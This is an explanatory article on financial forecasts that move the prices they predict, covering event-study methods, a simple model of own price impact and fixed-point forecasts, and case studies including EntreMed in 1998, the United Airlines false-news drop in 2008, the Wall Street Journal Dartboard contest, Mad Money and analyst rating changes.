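# Authoritative financial forecasts that move the prices they forecast

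## How a forecast can move the price it forecasts

A financial forecast is a prediction of the future price of an asset, such as a share, bond or currency. Banks, credit-rating agencies, central banks, newspapers and, lately, AI systems publish such forecasts, and traders act on them. People who come to believe that a share will rise tend to buy it, which pushes the price up. If a forecaster has enough followers, their trades can therefore make a forecast come true even if the forecaster had no foresight. A forecast can also prove wrong because too many people acted on it.

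Social scientists call a forecast performative when it changes the thing it describes. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount in *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with authority and reach would set off activity that altered the outcome, and he concluded that theory and statistics alone could never make economic forecasting work. Economists showed in 1954 that this conclusion was too strong. But the size of the effect in real markets is still hard to measure, because a well-informed forecast also moves the price by giving traders accurate information.

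### Information, attention and rules

A forecast can move a price through the information route, by revealing facts that investors didn't know. For example, an analyst learns that a manufacturer is getting few new orders and cuts her forecast for its shares. The price drops because the business is worth less than people thought. It would have dropped anyway once the company reported its sales, so her forecast mainly made the drop happen sooner.

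A forecast can also move a price by drawing attention to a share that investors had not been considering. Barber and Odean (2008), in *All That Glitters*, found that individual investors are net buyers of shares that are in the news, that trade unusually heavily or that have just had an extreme one-day return. They argue that attention affects these investors' buying more than their selling, because they choose what to buy from thousands of shares but mostly sell from the few they already own.

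The remaining route is through rules and contracts tied to credit ratings, which can force a sale or payment even if investors ignore the rating or disagree with it. A pension fund's rules may forbid it to hold bonds below a certain rating, so its manager may have to sell after a downgrade they think is wrong. A loan contract may require a company to pay cash if an agency downgrades it. Such clauses produce a cliff effect, a sudden large consequence when a rating crosses a set threshold.

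Price moves that come through attention or through a rule are *own price impact*, meaning that publication itself causes them rather than new information about the asset. Moves that happen because traders mistake a forecast with no new information for an informed one are also own price impact.

### How an event study works

Economists measure these moves with an event study, which compares how a price moved around a dated announcement with how it would normally have moved. *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) sets out the usual procedure. If a newspaper column recommends a share on a Tuesday, the researcher first chooses an event window, the days on which to look for an effect. The window normally includes at least the day of the announcement and the day after, to capture the effect of announcements made after the market closes. She then uses an earlier period, such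 as the 120 trading days before the window, to estimate how the share usually moves with the market. If it usually moves 1.2% for every 1% move in the market, and the market rises 1% on Tuesday, the share's expected return is 1.2%. If the share actually rises 4.2%, the abnormal return is the difference, 3.0%.

One share's return is weak evidence, since something else may have affected the company that day, so the researcher averages over many events. If the column recommended three more shares on other dates, and their abnormal returns were 1.5%, −0.5% and 2.0%, the average over all four, called the announcement effect, is 1.5%. To see whether it lasts, she adds the averages for the following days. If these are −0.4% and −0.5%, only 0.6% is left after two days. This loss of most of the announcement effect is called a reversal. Further gains on those days would have been called drift.

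MacKinlay's illustration uses 600 quarterly earnings announcements by the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index between 1989 and 1993. He counted an announcement as good news when earnings beat the analysts' average forecast by more than 2.5%, and as bad news when they fell short by more than that. On the day of the announcement, the average abnormal return was 0.965% for good-news shares and −0.679% for bad-news shares, while shares with no surprise hardly moved. The good-news shares had already gained about 1% over the previous 20 trading days, so some of the news had reached traders early. Their cumulative gain stayed roughly level over the next 20 days. The information route should produce this kind of lasting jump in price.

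The method works much better over days than over years. An error of 0.02 percentage points a day in the expected return is negligible in a two-day window, but over 250 trading days it adds up to 5 points, which is larger than most effects researchers look for. Kothari and Warner (2006), in *Econometrics of Event Studies*, therefore rate short-window methods as quite reliable and see serious limitations in windows of a year or more. They also warn about events that cluster on the same dates. If a forecaster issues 50 calls on one morning, a researcher who treats them as 50 independent tests will overstate the strength of the evidence.

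### What a fast price move leaves open

A price jump within seconds of publication is good evidence that people or programs acted on the publication, but it reveals little about why they acted. Traders who have learned a fact, a crowd that has noticed a stock, and a fund that is forced to sell can all send their orders at once, and an event study records the same abnormal return in each case.

The later path of the price gives some evidence of why it moved. A reversal suggests that the orders moved the price and the facts did not support it. The finance researcher Paul Tetlock found in 2009 that reversals after news stories are stronger when more of the content is stale. But a price can also fall back because new facts have superseded the old ones, and own price impact may not reverse if a forced sale does lasting damage to the company. Drift is also ambiguous, because it may mean that traders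 are slow to digest a fact or that the crowd is still growing.

*Accuracy of European Stock Target Prices* (2021) tested analysts' average 12-month price target for 50 large European shares between 2004 and 2019 and found no predictive power; extending each share's past average return did no worse. Yet the earlier studies it reviews all found that prices move significantly when analysts release their targets. This short-term move need not be own price impact, because an analyst may know something true about a company this week without knowing where its shares will be in a year.

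Better evidence comes from a natural experiment, a real event that changes one factor and leaves the others alone. One took place on the morning of Monday, September 8, 2008, when traders mistook a 2002 online newspaper story about the bankruptcy of United Airlines' parent company for news of a new filing. Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2009) reconstructed the morning in *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*. At 10:53, with the share price at $11.85, an employee of a financial information company sent a summary of the story to the Bloomberg service. By 11:00 the price had fallen as low as $3.00. NASDAQ halted trading at about 11:07, corrections followed, and trading resumed at 12:30 near $11.25. The share closed at $10.92, down 11.2% on the day.

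The case is useful because no new fact about the airline lay behind any of this. Carvalho and his co-authors estimated the price without the article from the share's past relation to the stock market, an index of airline shares and the oil price. The actual price did not return to that estimated path until the seventh day. They tested several explanations for the delay, including poor liquidity and that month's banking crisis, and found support for none. A forecaster who had predicted a fall and was scored on that Monday's close would have received credit even though no bankruptcy took place.

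### One equation for the strength of the effect

A simple equation makes it possible to compare cases:

P = V + λ(F − V)

V is the price the asset would have had without any published forecast, F is the published forecast, and P is the resulting price. The strength of own price impact, λ (lambda), is the share of the gap between V and F that publication closes. If V is $100, F is $110 and λ is 0.6, publication closes $6 of the $10 gap, so P is $106. The forecaster misses by $4 but would have missed by $10 without followers.

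| λ | Price when V = 100 and F = 110 | Forecast minus price |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 95 | 15 |
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 106 | 4 |
| 1 | 110 | 0 |

At λ = 0 the forecast has no influence on the price, and its accuracy is a fair measure of skill. At λ = 1 every forecast comes true, so if the forecaster had published $150, the price would have gone to $150. Between 0 and 1 the forecast is partly self-fulfilling, because publishing it moves the price closer to it. A negative λ makes the forecast self-defeating. This can happen in commodity markets, where a forecast of high wheat prices leads farmers to plant more wheat and the larger harvest lowers the price.

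A fixed point is a forecast that is still correct after people have reacted to it, so that P = F. The miss in the equation, (1 − λ)(F − V), is zero if F equals V, or if λ equals 1, in which case every forecast is a fixed point. Somebody who pays forecasters for accuracy would like them to publish fixed points, but *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that the standard scoring methods, which assume that a forecast has no influence on the outcome, generally fail to reward this.

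The equation has no term for new facts. If the forecaster also revealed facts worth $6 a share, the price would reach $106 even with λ at zero, and calculating λ from the raw price move would wrongly give 0.6. The value of the facts has to be subtracted from the price move first. Nobody observes V directly, so an event study uses the expected return as a stand-in, and the United Airlines case uses the estimated path.

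### When a public forecast can still be correct

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the self-fulfilling forecast its name in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He tells a parable about the Last National Bank, which is solvent in 1932 but is ruined when a rumour of insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their money. He contrasts this with predictions about Halley's comet, which do not influence its orbit. In Merton's account, the prophecy is false at first but becomes true through the behaviour it provokes, and the prophet can then cite the bank's ruin as proof of having been right all along. He mentions the self-defeating kind, which he calls the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote. The investor George Soros later based a theory of markets, reflexivity, on similar feedback between beliefs and outcomes.

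Merton's bank has two fixed points, survival and failure, because whichever outcome is forecast will happen if depositors believe the forecast. A forecaster therefore cannot use accuracy alone to choose which forecast to publish.

Morgenstern had worried about the opposite case, in which no forecast comes true. If a forecaster corrects the number for the public's reaction, the public reacts to the corrected number too, and so on without end. The economists Grunberg and Modigliani answered him for prices in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon did so the same year for election forecasts, where voters may rally to the predicted winner or the underdog. Both papers allow any relation between forecast and outcome, including a curved one, provided that the outcome stays within limits and the relation is continuous, meaning that a small change in the published forecast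 leads to only a small change in the outcome.

A price that must lie between $0 and $200 illustrates their argument. The price cannot be below a forecast of $0 or above a forecast of $200. So as the published forecast rises from $0 to $200, the resulting price starts at or above the forecast and ends at or below it. If the price never jumps along the way, it must equal the forecast at some point, and that forecast is correct.

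The philosopher Roger Buck took this to mean that a forecaster could reach a correct forecast by repeatedly correcting for the public's reaction, as long as the corrections converged. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) called that a tempting mistake in *Reflexive Prediction*. With V at $100 and λ at −1.5, a forecast of $110 produces a price of $85, a corrected forecast of $85 produces $122.50, and the next correction misses by even more. Even so, a forecast of $100 would be correct, and a forecaster who knows how the public reacts can publish it straight away.

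It is hard for a forecaster to know how people will react. Suppose farmers expect a wheat price of $90 and plant accordingly, which would lead to a price of $100. Each extra dollar they expect lowers the actual price by 50 cents. A forecaster who didn't publish her forecast would be correct to predict $100. If she publishes $100 and the farmers believe her, they plant more and the price falls to $95. The correct public forecast is about $96.70 if the farmers believe her fully, but $98 if they move their expectations only halfway towards her number. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects to the 1954 result on the grounds that the forecaster must know how far people will believe her, and may never find the correct forecast even though it exists. The equation with λ also leaves out part of the farmers' reaction, because it assumes that publishing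 V changes nothing, whereas these farmers change their plans when they hear V itself.

Other critics doubt that a correct forecast exists as often as the theorem suggests. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in an economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may fail to exist, even in otherwise well-behaved cases, unless the forecaster draws on a very narrow class of data. The sociologist Richard Henshel objected to the assumption of continuity, arguing that people's reactions are rarely continuous. In finance, contracts with thresholds give some support to his objection. If traders push a price to $110 whenever the forecast is below $100, and to $90 whenever it is $100 or more, no published forecast can be correct.

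Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that forecasts can be correct in a weaker sense even with such jumps. A forecaster who can observe many outcomes and choose her numbers partly at random can always find a method whose forecasts match the outcomes on average. In the example with the jump, she could toss a coin each day to choose between $99.99 and $100. The forecasts and the resulting prices would then both average about $100, though each forecast would miss by about $10. Perdomo gives examples with the same defect, in which forecasts pass every test of this kind but explain none of the variation in outcomes.

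## EntreMed, 1998: a share price surge without new information

A forecaster who wants to allow for the public's reaction needs some idea of how large it can be. One of the largest reactions on record followed a newspaper article about EntreMed, a small biotechnology company in Rockville, Maryland. The article contained no price forecast, but nearly everything in it had already appeared in print, so it is a good test of how far publication alone can move a price.

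EntreMed had never made a profit. It was relying on two proteins, angiostatin and endostatin, which it had licensed from Children's Hospital in Boston. Judah Folkman, a researcher there, wanted to starve tumours by stopping new blood vessels from growing into them, an approach that worked in mice.

### From *Nature* to the front page

*Nature* made the endostatin results its cover story in late November 1997. Several newspapers also reported them, including the New York Times in a less prominent article. EntreMed's shares rose 28% to $15.25 on November 28, according to the Los Angeles Times article *EntreMed Stock Rides Wave of Optimism About 2 Drugs*. But on Friday, May 1, 1998, the shares closed at $12.063, almost back to where they had been before the *Nature* paper.

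On Sunday, May 3, the New York Times ran a front-page story about the two drugs. It described the mouse experiments and quoted enthusiastic scientists, among them the Nobel laureate James Watson, who compared Folkman's likely place in history to Darwin's. On Monday the shares opened at $85, slipped to around $50 by mid-morning and closed at $51.813, up 330% from Friday's close. Traders bought and sold 23.5 million shares that day, Strickland reported in the trade publication BioWorld, although EntreMed had only 12.3 million outstanding. *EntreMed stock skyrockets* (CNNfn, 1998) put the gain in the company's market value at $509 million.

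Other biotechnology shares rose as well. Bristol-Myers Squibb, a large drug company and EntreMed's partner on angiostatin, gained $3.50 a share, or about 3%. EntreMed closed above $30 in the following three weeks.

The finance researchers Gur Huberman and Tomer Regev made the case famous in 2001. They argue that the Sunday story contained no new information, since *Nature* and the Times itself had reported the breakthrough more than five months earlier. In their view, enthusiastic public attention was enough to produce a permanent rise in the price. EntreMed's chief financial officer, Nelson Campbell, similarly told reporters at the time that the article had made more people aware of the research and that there were no new findings.

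A 330% rise on the first trading day after a front-page story is unlikely to have had another cause. But Huberman and Regev studied this case because the move was extraordinary, so it can't show how often a prominent repeat of old news moves a price. It also can't separate the effects of the story's placement, tone and quotations, which all reached readers on the same Sunday.

### Was anything in the story new?

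David Steinberg, an analyst who covered EntreMed, told Strickland that most of the article was old news to people who followed the company. But he hadn't known the timetable for human trials, or that the head of the National Cancer Institute had called the drugs the institute's top priority. Both affect the company's value, because an earlier trial brings any revenue forward and the institute's support makes a good trial more likely.

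It is hard to see how they could justify the size of the rise. If nearly all of EntreMed's value came from the chance that its drugs would work, and the profits from success stayed the same, investors would have had to raise their estimate of that chance to 4.3 times Friday's level. Steinberg thought the price had probably risen too far. His target had been $22. If that was roughly the right value, about $10 of Monday's $40 gain corrected a price that had been too low, and the other $30 was excess. Analysts' targets are poor guides to value, but others were cautious too. Jim Pluda, a cancer specialist at the National Cancer Institute, pointed out that earlier compounds had cured mice and then failed in people.

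The editor's choice could also be information. A reader who already knew about the *Nature* paper might reason that the Times would only put the story on its front page after checking with experts. Martineau and Mondria (2022) model such choices in *News Selection and Asset Pricing Implications*. In their model, a newspaper can report on only one company and picks the one whose prospects have become most uncertain. Investors therefore learn from the headline alone that the company has become riskier, which lowers its share price, and good news in the article has to make up for that fall. This mechanism would have made EntreMed's rise smaller. An editor's judgement that the science was sound would have pushed the price up, but the model doesn't include such judgements.

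The Bloomberg terminal, a data and news service for finance professionals, provides better evidence on placement. Bloomberg pins up to three articles to the top of its news screen. Articles that its editors mark as most important always get a pinned slot, while those in the next category get one only if a slot is free when they come out. This is a natural experiment, because the placement of the second group depends on how much other news there is and not on what the articles contain.

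*Front-Page News* (Fedyk, 2024) compares pinned and unpinned articles from that second group. In the first ten minutes, the pinned ones led to 240% more trading and 176% larger price moves. The placement carried no information about the content. In a survey reported in Fedyk's 2017 draft, *Front Page News*, 150 finance professionals saw the headlines without their positions and picked the pinned article as the more important one 48% of the time, no better than guessing.

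In the draft, the gap between the average price moves after pinned and unpinned articles shrank from 0.34 percentage points after two days to 0.08 after fifteen. Pinning an article on Bloomberg therefore mostly made traders react sooner to information that prices would have reflected anyway. EntreMed's investors had already had five months to react, so a delay of this kind explains little of the surge in May.

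### What a lasting rise can show

| Date | EntreMed share price |
|---|---|
| Before the *Nature* paper, November 1997 | about $11.90 |
| November 28, 1997 | $15.25 |
| Friday, May 1, 1998 | $12.06 |
| Monday, May 4, 1998, opening | $85.00 |
| Monday, May 4, 1998, close | $51.81 |
| The three following weeks | closes above $30 |
| Mid-1999, shortly before human trials | $22.38 |

The clearest sign that buyers' enthusiasm had itself pushed up the price is the reversal on the Monday. The shares opened at $85 and had fallen by $33 at the close, although no new trial result came out that day.

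The part of the rise that lasted is harder to interpret, because both new information and attention can have lasting effects. The closes above $30 therefore don't necessarily count against Huberman and Regev. If attention affects buying more than selling, as Barber and Odean argue, a burst of publicity can bring in more buyers than sellers. Investors who thought the price too high could bet against it only by borrowing shares and selling them, which was risky with a share that had just gone from $12 to $85.

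A higher share price can also make a company more valuable by letting it raise more money from new shares. Welch, writing for BioWorld, reported that EntreMed sold new shares at just under $21 each to pay for trials of endostatin. At the old price of about $12, the same number of shares would have raised over 40% less. Even if publicity alone had kept the price up, EntreMed would still have had more money for research.

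The drugs did not work as well as the front-page story had suggested. In the first human trial of endostatin, tumours shrank in two of 28 patients with advanced cancer, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Endostatin shows no toxicity and some clinical activity in latest report* (2002). In a later trial of 42 patients with neuroendocrine tumours, scans showed no clinically relevant response in any of them, according to *Tumor Angiogenesis*, a review of the field. EntreMed gave up its rights to both proteins in 2004, as BioCentury reported in *Alchemgen Therapeutics Inc., EntreMed, The Children's Medical Center Corp. deal* (2004). China approved endostatin for a form of lung cancer, but *Angiogenesis Inhibitors for Head and Neck Squamous Cell Carcinoma Treatment* notes that no other country's regulator had followed.

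These results don't prove that $52 was too high in May 1998, because a small chance of a cancer cure is worth something even if the cure later fails. The company's more recent troubles are even weaker evidence about the 1998 price. EntreMed became CASI Pharmaceuticals and moved on to other drugs, and in February 2026 it announced that Nasdaq would delist it (CASI Pharmaceuticals, 2026).

### How prices react to repeated news

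Studies of thousands of stories can show whether EntreMed was an exception. *All the News That's Fit to Reprint* (Tetlock, 2011) measured how stale each news story was by comparing its text with the previous ten stories about the same firm. Share prices moved less on stale stories than on fresh ones, so investors recognise repetition to some extent. But the return on the day of a stale story tended to reverse over the following week, so they don't discount repetition enough. Individual investors traded more aggressively on news when it was stale, and the reversals were larger in the shares they traded most.

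Some kinds of repetition are harder to spot. Fedyk and Hodson (2023), in *When can the market identify old news?*, used 17 million articles from the Bloomberg terminal to compare reprints, which repeat a single earlier story, with recombinations, which combine old facts from several stories. Recombinations led to larger price moves and reversals. In an experiment detailed in their 2019 draft, 41 finance professionals rated the novelty of headlines about invented companies on a seven-point scale. They gave new headlines an average of 4.52, recombinations 3.03 and reprints 2.61, although both kinds of old headline repeated the same proportion of earlier words.

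The EntreMed article resembled a recombination, since it combined published mouse results with the company's plans and scientists' opinions, but its effect was far larger than usual. In the 2019 draft, shifting a tenth of a firm's stories from reprints to recombinations was associated with a price move only 0.13 percentage points larger on the next trading day. From 2001 to 2014, price reactions to old news as a whole weakened, while the extra reaction to recombinations grew.

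Stale news can also move a whole market. Birz (2017), in *Stale Economic News, Media and the Stock Market*, found that newspaper stories repeating old unemployment figures predicted the next week's return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The effect completely reversed the following week. A forecaster who followed the headlines and was scored after one week could have earned credit for a temporary move.

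### United Airlines, 2008: an old story with a new date

The article that made United Airlines' shares fall in September 2008 was also old, but this time traders thought it was new. The Chicago Tribune had published it in December 2002. On the night of Saturday, September 6, a link to it appeared in a list of popular business stories on the website of the Sun-Sentinel, a Florida newspaper. The Los Angeles Times' *United it fell* traces the events to someone who came across the article while looking up airline cancellation policies late at night.

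Google's crawler, a program that searches websites for new pages, found the link within 19 minutes of its previous visit. The article itself had no date, but the Sun-Sentinel's page displayed September 7, 2008 above it, so Google News indexed it as a new story, as Cohen, a Google product manager, explained in *Update on United Airlines story* (2008).

This did no visible harm for about 33 hours, and on Monday morning United's shares traded normally for almost an hour and a half. Then a researcher at Income Securities Advisors, an investment newsletter, sent the article to subscribers through Bloomberg terminals, and the price collapsed. The Columbia Journalism Review, in *UAL and Bloomberg, Revisited* (2008), concluded that the terminals had spread the error, not the internet. Automated services had given the article a false date, but it was the researcher who sent it to traders, missing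 that the text mentioned a United share price of 97 cents when the shares were trading at about $12.

Bloomberg carried United's denial within 25 minutes of the researcher's message, but the price took much longer to recover. It fell as low as $9.12 on Thursday, September 11. From Tuesday to Friday it averaged 19% below what Carvalho and colleagues estimated it would have been without the article. The price then recovered fully, and the average gap from September 16 to 24 was only 0.3%.

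Carvalho and his co-authors distinguish false news of this kind from the stale news about EntreMed. United's 2002 bankruptcy had no bearing on its profits in 2008, so once traders knew the article's age, they had a clear reason to reverse the whole fall in the share price. In May 1998, by contrast, the mouse results still mattered to EntreMed's future. The article was broadly accurate, so nobody could issue a correction, and investors had to judge for themselves how much of the price rise was justified.

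As with EntreMed, the reaction spread to other companies. Shares in American, Continental, Delta and US Airways fell 25.6% to 31.8% at their lowest points on the Monday and closed 2.5% to 5.3% down. American's shares took about as long as United's to return to their estimated path. Nasdaq let the trades in United's shares stand, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tribune, Google trade blame in United Airlines stock fiasco*, so investors who had sold near $3 could not recover their losses.

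## The Wall Street Journal dartboard contest: scoring stock pickers whose picks move prices

EntreMed and United Airlines were single, extreme events. The Wall Street Journal's Investment Dartboard column offers evidence on ordinary stock tips, because it ran every month from October 1988 to 2002 and had a comparison group. In each round, four investment professionals picked one stock each, and four other people threw darts at the stock tables on the Journal's office wall. The idea came from the Princeton economist Burton Malkiel, who threw the first dart. He had written in 1973 that a blindfolded monkey throwing darts could choose stocks as well as the experts, since prices already reflect public information.

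### The rules and the final score

Rounds lasted one month at first. In 1990 the Wall Street Journal extended them to six months, partly because it suspected that publicity was lifting the picks, as Georgette Jasen explained in the newspaper's *Journal's Dartboard Retires After 14 Years of Stock Picks* (2002). The Journal ignored dividends and measured each gain from the price at 4 p.m. on the day before publication, so a jump on the morning the column appeared counted in the professional's favour. By the end, the rules excluded companies worth less than $50 million and shares with less than $100,000 of trading a day. That trading minimum was low enough that ten readers spending $10,000 each could double a day's trading in a stock.

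Over 142 six-month rounds, the professionals' picks gained an average of 10.2%, compared with 3.5% for the darts' picks and 5.6% for the Dow Jones index. The professionals beat the darts in 87 rounds and lost in 55. They beat the Dow in 76 and lost in 66, but coin tosses would produce a record at least that good more than 20% of the time. A new round began each month, so the rounds overlapped and provide far less evidence than 142 independent trials would.

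A few huge winners raised the professionals' average. The best was Quarterdeck, a software company whose shares rose 244% in the first half of 1995. With four picks a round, this pick added about 0.4 percentage points to the professionals' average over the whole contest. By the autumn of 1998, long after the scoring window had closed, the shares had fallen from $11.625 to 37.5 cents.

### How far the column moved its own picks

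Barber and Loeffler (1993), in *The “Dartboard” Column*, measured an average abnormal return of 4% over two days when the professionals' picks appeared, nearly twice what earlier studies of analysts' recommendations had found. Trading volume doubled. Part of the gain reversed within 25 trading days, and they concluded that naive buying and real information had both contributed to the initial rise.

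The dart picks make a useful control group because they appeared in the same column without an expert's endorsement. Liang, Ramchander and Sharma (1995), in *The Performance of Stocks*, compared 120 expert picks with 120 dart picks from October 1988 to June 1991. They measured abnormal returns from the close before publication, the same starting point the contest used for its scores.

| Time from publication | Professionals' picks | Darts' picks |
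|---|---|---|
| Publication day and the next day | 3.66% | −0.26% |
| About one week | 2.35% | 0.25% |
| About one month | 0.89% | 0.76% |
| About two months | −1.51% | 1.51% |
| About four months | −6.31% | −0.96% |
| About six months | −9.22% | 0.12% |

The prices of the stocks picked by dart did not move measurably when the column appeared, so readers were responding to the professionals' endorsement and not merely to a mention in the Journal. Who wins also depends on the length of the scoring window. The professionals are clearly ahead after a week and level with the darts after a month, but they trail by nine points after six months.

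That last result is hard to reconcile with the Journal's own tally, in which the professionals lead comfortably after six months. The study covers only the early years, which may explain the difference, but its method may also be responsible. Liang, Ramchander and Sharma estimated each stock's normal return from 250 trading days that ended about six months before publication. If the professionals picked shares that had been rising unusually fast, this estimate would be too high, and an ordinary performance would look like a loss. An error of about 0.07 percentage points a day would account for the entire 9.22%. Over the first month, the same error would explain roughly half of the drop from 3.66% to 0.89%.

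Albert and Smaby (1996), in *Market response to analyst recommendations in the “dartboard” column*, estimated normal returns from a period after publication instead. They found a similar jump on publication day but no significant reversal. They took this as support for the information route, though they could not rule out that readers' buying had an effect. Their method has the opposite weakness, which is that it can hide a real reversal. If the picks slid for months after the column appeared, the slide would be counted as part of the estimated normal return.

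Bing Liang (not the Liang of the 1995 study) reached the opposite conclusion in *Price Pressure* (1999). He found that the two-day jump, which he attributed mainly to uninformed investors, reversed within fifteen days. In finance, price pressure means a price move caused by orders alone, so it is a form of own price impact. Investors who followed the experts lost an average of 3.8% over six months, adjusted for risk.

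### Past winners drew more followers

The Journal invited the two best professionals from each round back for the next. Allen and Awang-Damit, in *The Wall Street Journal Investment Dartboard* (1998), used this rule to test whether a good record increased a forecaster's influence. In the 1990 and 1991 columns, returning winners' picks had an abnormal return of 3.28% on publication day, against 2.60% for newcomers' picks. Winners who had done better in the previous round tended to have picks whose prices jumped slightly more in the next, but the relation was weak.

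Albert and Smaby also found that the market reacted differently to returning analysts, and suggested that investors were sensibly following people who might be more skilled. But in Allen and Awang-Damit's data, both groups' gains had almost disappeared after 20 trading days, which would be surprising if the winners had known more. *The investment value of analysts' recommendations*, a study of the contests from 1990 to 1996, found that excellent individual scores were less common among people who had taken part more often. Luck would produce the same pattern, because a few good picks can give a newcomer an excellent average that is hard to maintain.

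This creates a feedback problem for anyone who ranks forecasters by results. A lucky winner gains followers, whose orders make the next pick look good for at least a few days. In a contest with short rounds, that boost could be enough to win again.

### One pick scored from two starting prices

Suppose a professional picks a share that closes at $50 on the day before publication. Readers buy it, and within two days the price rises 4% to $52. Six months later the price is $53, and the market has risen 5%. The Journal measures the gain from $50, so the professional has made 6% and beaten the market. A reader who bought at $52 has gained only 1.9% and would have done better with an index fund.

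The reader's result doesn't show whether the professional has skill. If the $2 jump came from readers' orders and had vanished before the end of the round, the share would have reached $53 without the column, and the professional deserves the full 6%. Measuring from $52 would penalise them for a temporary rise that didn't affect their final score. If readers' orders caused the jump and it was still in the price at the end, the share would otherwise have stood at about $51. The professional's contribution is then 1.9%, and they have lost to the market. If the jump instead reflected facts the professional had uncovered, they earned the 6% even though the jump lasted.

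Measuring returns from the price after publication always shows what followers earned, but it measures the picker's skill only if the jump was the pick's own effect on the price and lasted until the end of the round. Extending the rounds to six months was sensible because it gave a temporary jump time to fade.

A rough version of this correction takes a 4% jump off the professionals' average gain of 10.2% in the final tally. That leaves about 6.0%, just above the Dow's 5.6%. Malkiel pointed out that their picks were also riskier than the market. The typical pick tended to move 1.16% for every 1% move in the market, a figure that Kerl and Walter (2006), in *Market Responses to Buy Recommendations Issued by German Personal Finance Magazines*, take from Barber and Loeffler. With the Dow up 5.6%, an investor would expect such a share to gain a little over 6% without any skill in picking it, which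 eliminates the professionals' lead over the Dow. The calculation applies figures from the contest's early years to all 142 rounds and assumes that the whole jump lasted, so it is the least favourable case for the professionals, who still beat the darts by 2.5 percentage points.

Dividends may close that gap. The professionals preferred fast-growing companies that paid low dividends, and the contest did not penalize them for it. Dickens and Shelor (2003), in *Pros win! Pros win!… or do they?*, found that the professionals beat the darts on price gains, but the difference disappeared once dividends were counted. They noted that this supported a 1994 analysis by Malkiel and Gilbert Metcalf. Atkins and Sundali (1997), in *Portfolio managers versus the darts*, found that the professionals had a wide lead over the darts but no statistically significant lead over any of five market indices. The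 contest gives little reason to think that the professionals could beat an index fund, and Malkiel had said from the start that it used too few stocks to be a fair test.

### Mad Money: counting the audience

Nobody knows how many readers of the Dartboard column acted on it. The data are better for television, because the company Nielsen estimates how many people watch each programme. Engelberg, Sasseville and Williams (2009), in *Market Madness?*, used Nielsen's estimates to study *Mad Money*, a show on the business channel CNBC in which Jim Cramer, a former hedge fund manager, recommends stocks. Their sample was 391 stocks that he first recommended between November 2005 and June 2006.

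The show went out at 6 p.m., after the New York Stock Exchange had closed. By the next morning's opening, the recommended shares had an average abnormal return of 3.38%. The average was 6.69% for the smallest companies and 0.67% for the largest. After-hours trading records show that the rise came within the hour of the broadcast, with almost no movement earlier in the evening. If Cramer had merely been repeating the day's news, prices should have moved before he spoke.

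The audience figures add stronger evidence. The 6 p.m. show drew between 73,000 and 304,000 viewers, and the overnight jump was larger when more households with incomes above $60,000 were watching. An increase of one standard deviation, or about 34,000 such households, added more than 0.8 percentage points to the jump. The number of poorer households made no detectable difference, presumably because they own few shares. A company's prospects don't depend on how many people watch television on a given night, so this part of the jump looks like own price impact. But eventful days in the market could both attract viewers and make them keener to buy, so the comparison is not a natural experiment.

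Prices later fell back for shares with no other news about the company. These had gained 3.8% overnight, but their cumulative abnormal return was down to 1.1% after 50 trading days. The return on shares that were also in the news rose from 2.0% to 2.7%. Much of that contrast probably reflects company size, because larger companies get more coverage and their share prices are harder to move. The study found no clear evidence that Cramer could pick stocks, though eight months is a short period in which to detect skill.

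Some traders expected the reversal. Short selling, the sale of borrowed shares to bet on a fall, rose by about two-thirds on the day after a recommendation. The cost of borrowing rose most for the shares that had jumped most, which helps to explain why short sellers didn't remove the whole excess at once. Cramer's advice to sell had much weaker effects, according to the published version of *Market Madness?*. This fits Barber and Odean's argument that attention affects buying more than selling.

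### Shares that few analysts follow

Audience size matters less when many analysts already follow a share. In *Market Reaction To Business Week 'Inside Wall Street' Column*, Sant and Zaman (1996) studied a magazine column that often quoted analysts on promising companies. Favourable mentions raised the price only of shares that fewer than twenty analysts followed, and the rise was larger for shares with fewer analysts.

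New information could explain this, because a magazine is more likely to reveal something new about an obscure company. Price pressure could also explain it, because obscure companies tend to be small and a modest number of orders can move their shares. The later returns favour price pressure, because the less-followed shares lost their gains over the next six months. Sant and Zaman described the column as a self-fulfilling prophecy that eventually lost money for the investors who believed it.

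Press tips can also contain real information, however. Kerl and Walter examined 2,860 buy recommendations in German personal finance magazines from 1995 to 2003 and attributed more than half of the price reaction to lasting information. They found only temporary price pressure for fashionable, expensive shares, but none for shares that were cheap relative to book value, which investors were neglecting at the time.

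### Trading ahead of the column

Anyone who knows a pick in advance could profit from the predictable price jump. Liang, Ramchander and Sharma warned that the Dartboard professionals had a reason to recommend shares they already owned, although they saw no consistent price rise before publication. Allen and Awang-Damit, however, found that returning winners' picks rose about 1% two days before the column, and suggested that the analysts might have told their clients first. The crew of *Mad Money* could also have traded early, because CNBC usually taped the show before broadcasting it, but Engelberg and colleagues found no price response during the taping.

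R. Foster Winans acted on this incentive in 1983, when he was one of the writers of Heard on the Street, a Wall Street Journal column that discussed individual shares and often moved their prices. He began telling Peter Brant, a stockbroker at Kidder Peabody, what the column would cover and when. Over about four months, Brant and his associates traded ahead of about 27 columns, made a net profit of about $690,000, and shared part of it with Winans.

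The traders paid Winans to tell them what the Journal's readers would see the next morning. His articles used material that others could have gathered, with no inside information from the companies he covered, and he had agreed with the traders not to alter the column to suit their positions. In 1987 the US Supreme Court unanimously upheld his convictions for mail and wire fraud, ruling that the column's contents and publication schedule were the newspaper's property until it printed them. The justices split four to four on his securities fraud conviction, which left it in place.

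## Analyst upgrades and downgrades: price moves within minutes

Newspaper columns and television tips mostly reach individual investors, while analysts at brokerage firms write for professional investors, who can trade far larger amounts. Each analyst follows a group of companies and rates their shares on a scale that usually runs from buy through hold to sell. An upgrade raises a share's rating, and a downgrade lowers it.

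*Do Brokerage Analysts' Recommendations Have Investment Value?* (Womack, 1996) studied new buy and sell recommendations that 14 major US brokerages issued between 1989 and 1991. In the three days around publication, the average abnormal return was about 3.0% for new buys and −4.7% for new sells. Shares with a new buy rating then gained another 2.4% within a month, and shares with a new sell rating lost another 9.1% over six months.

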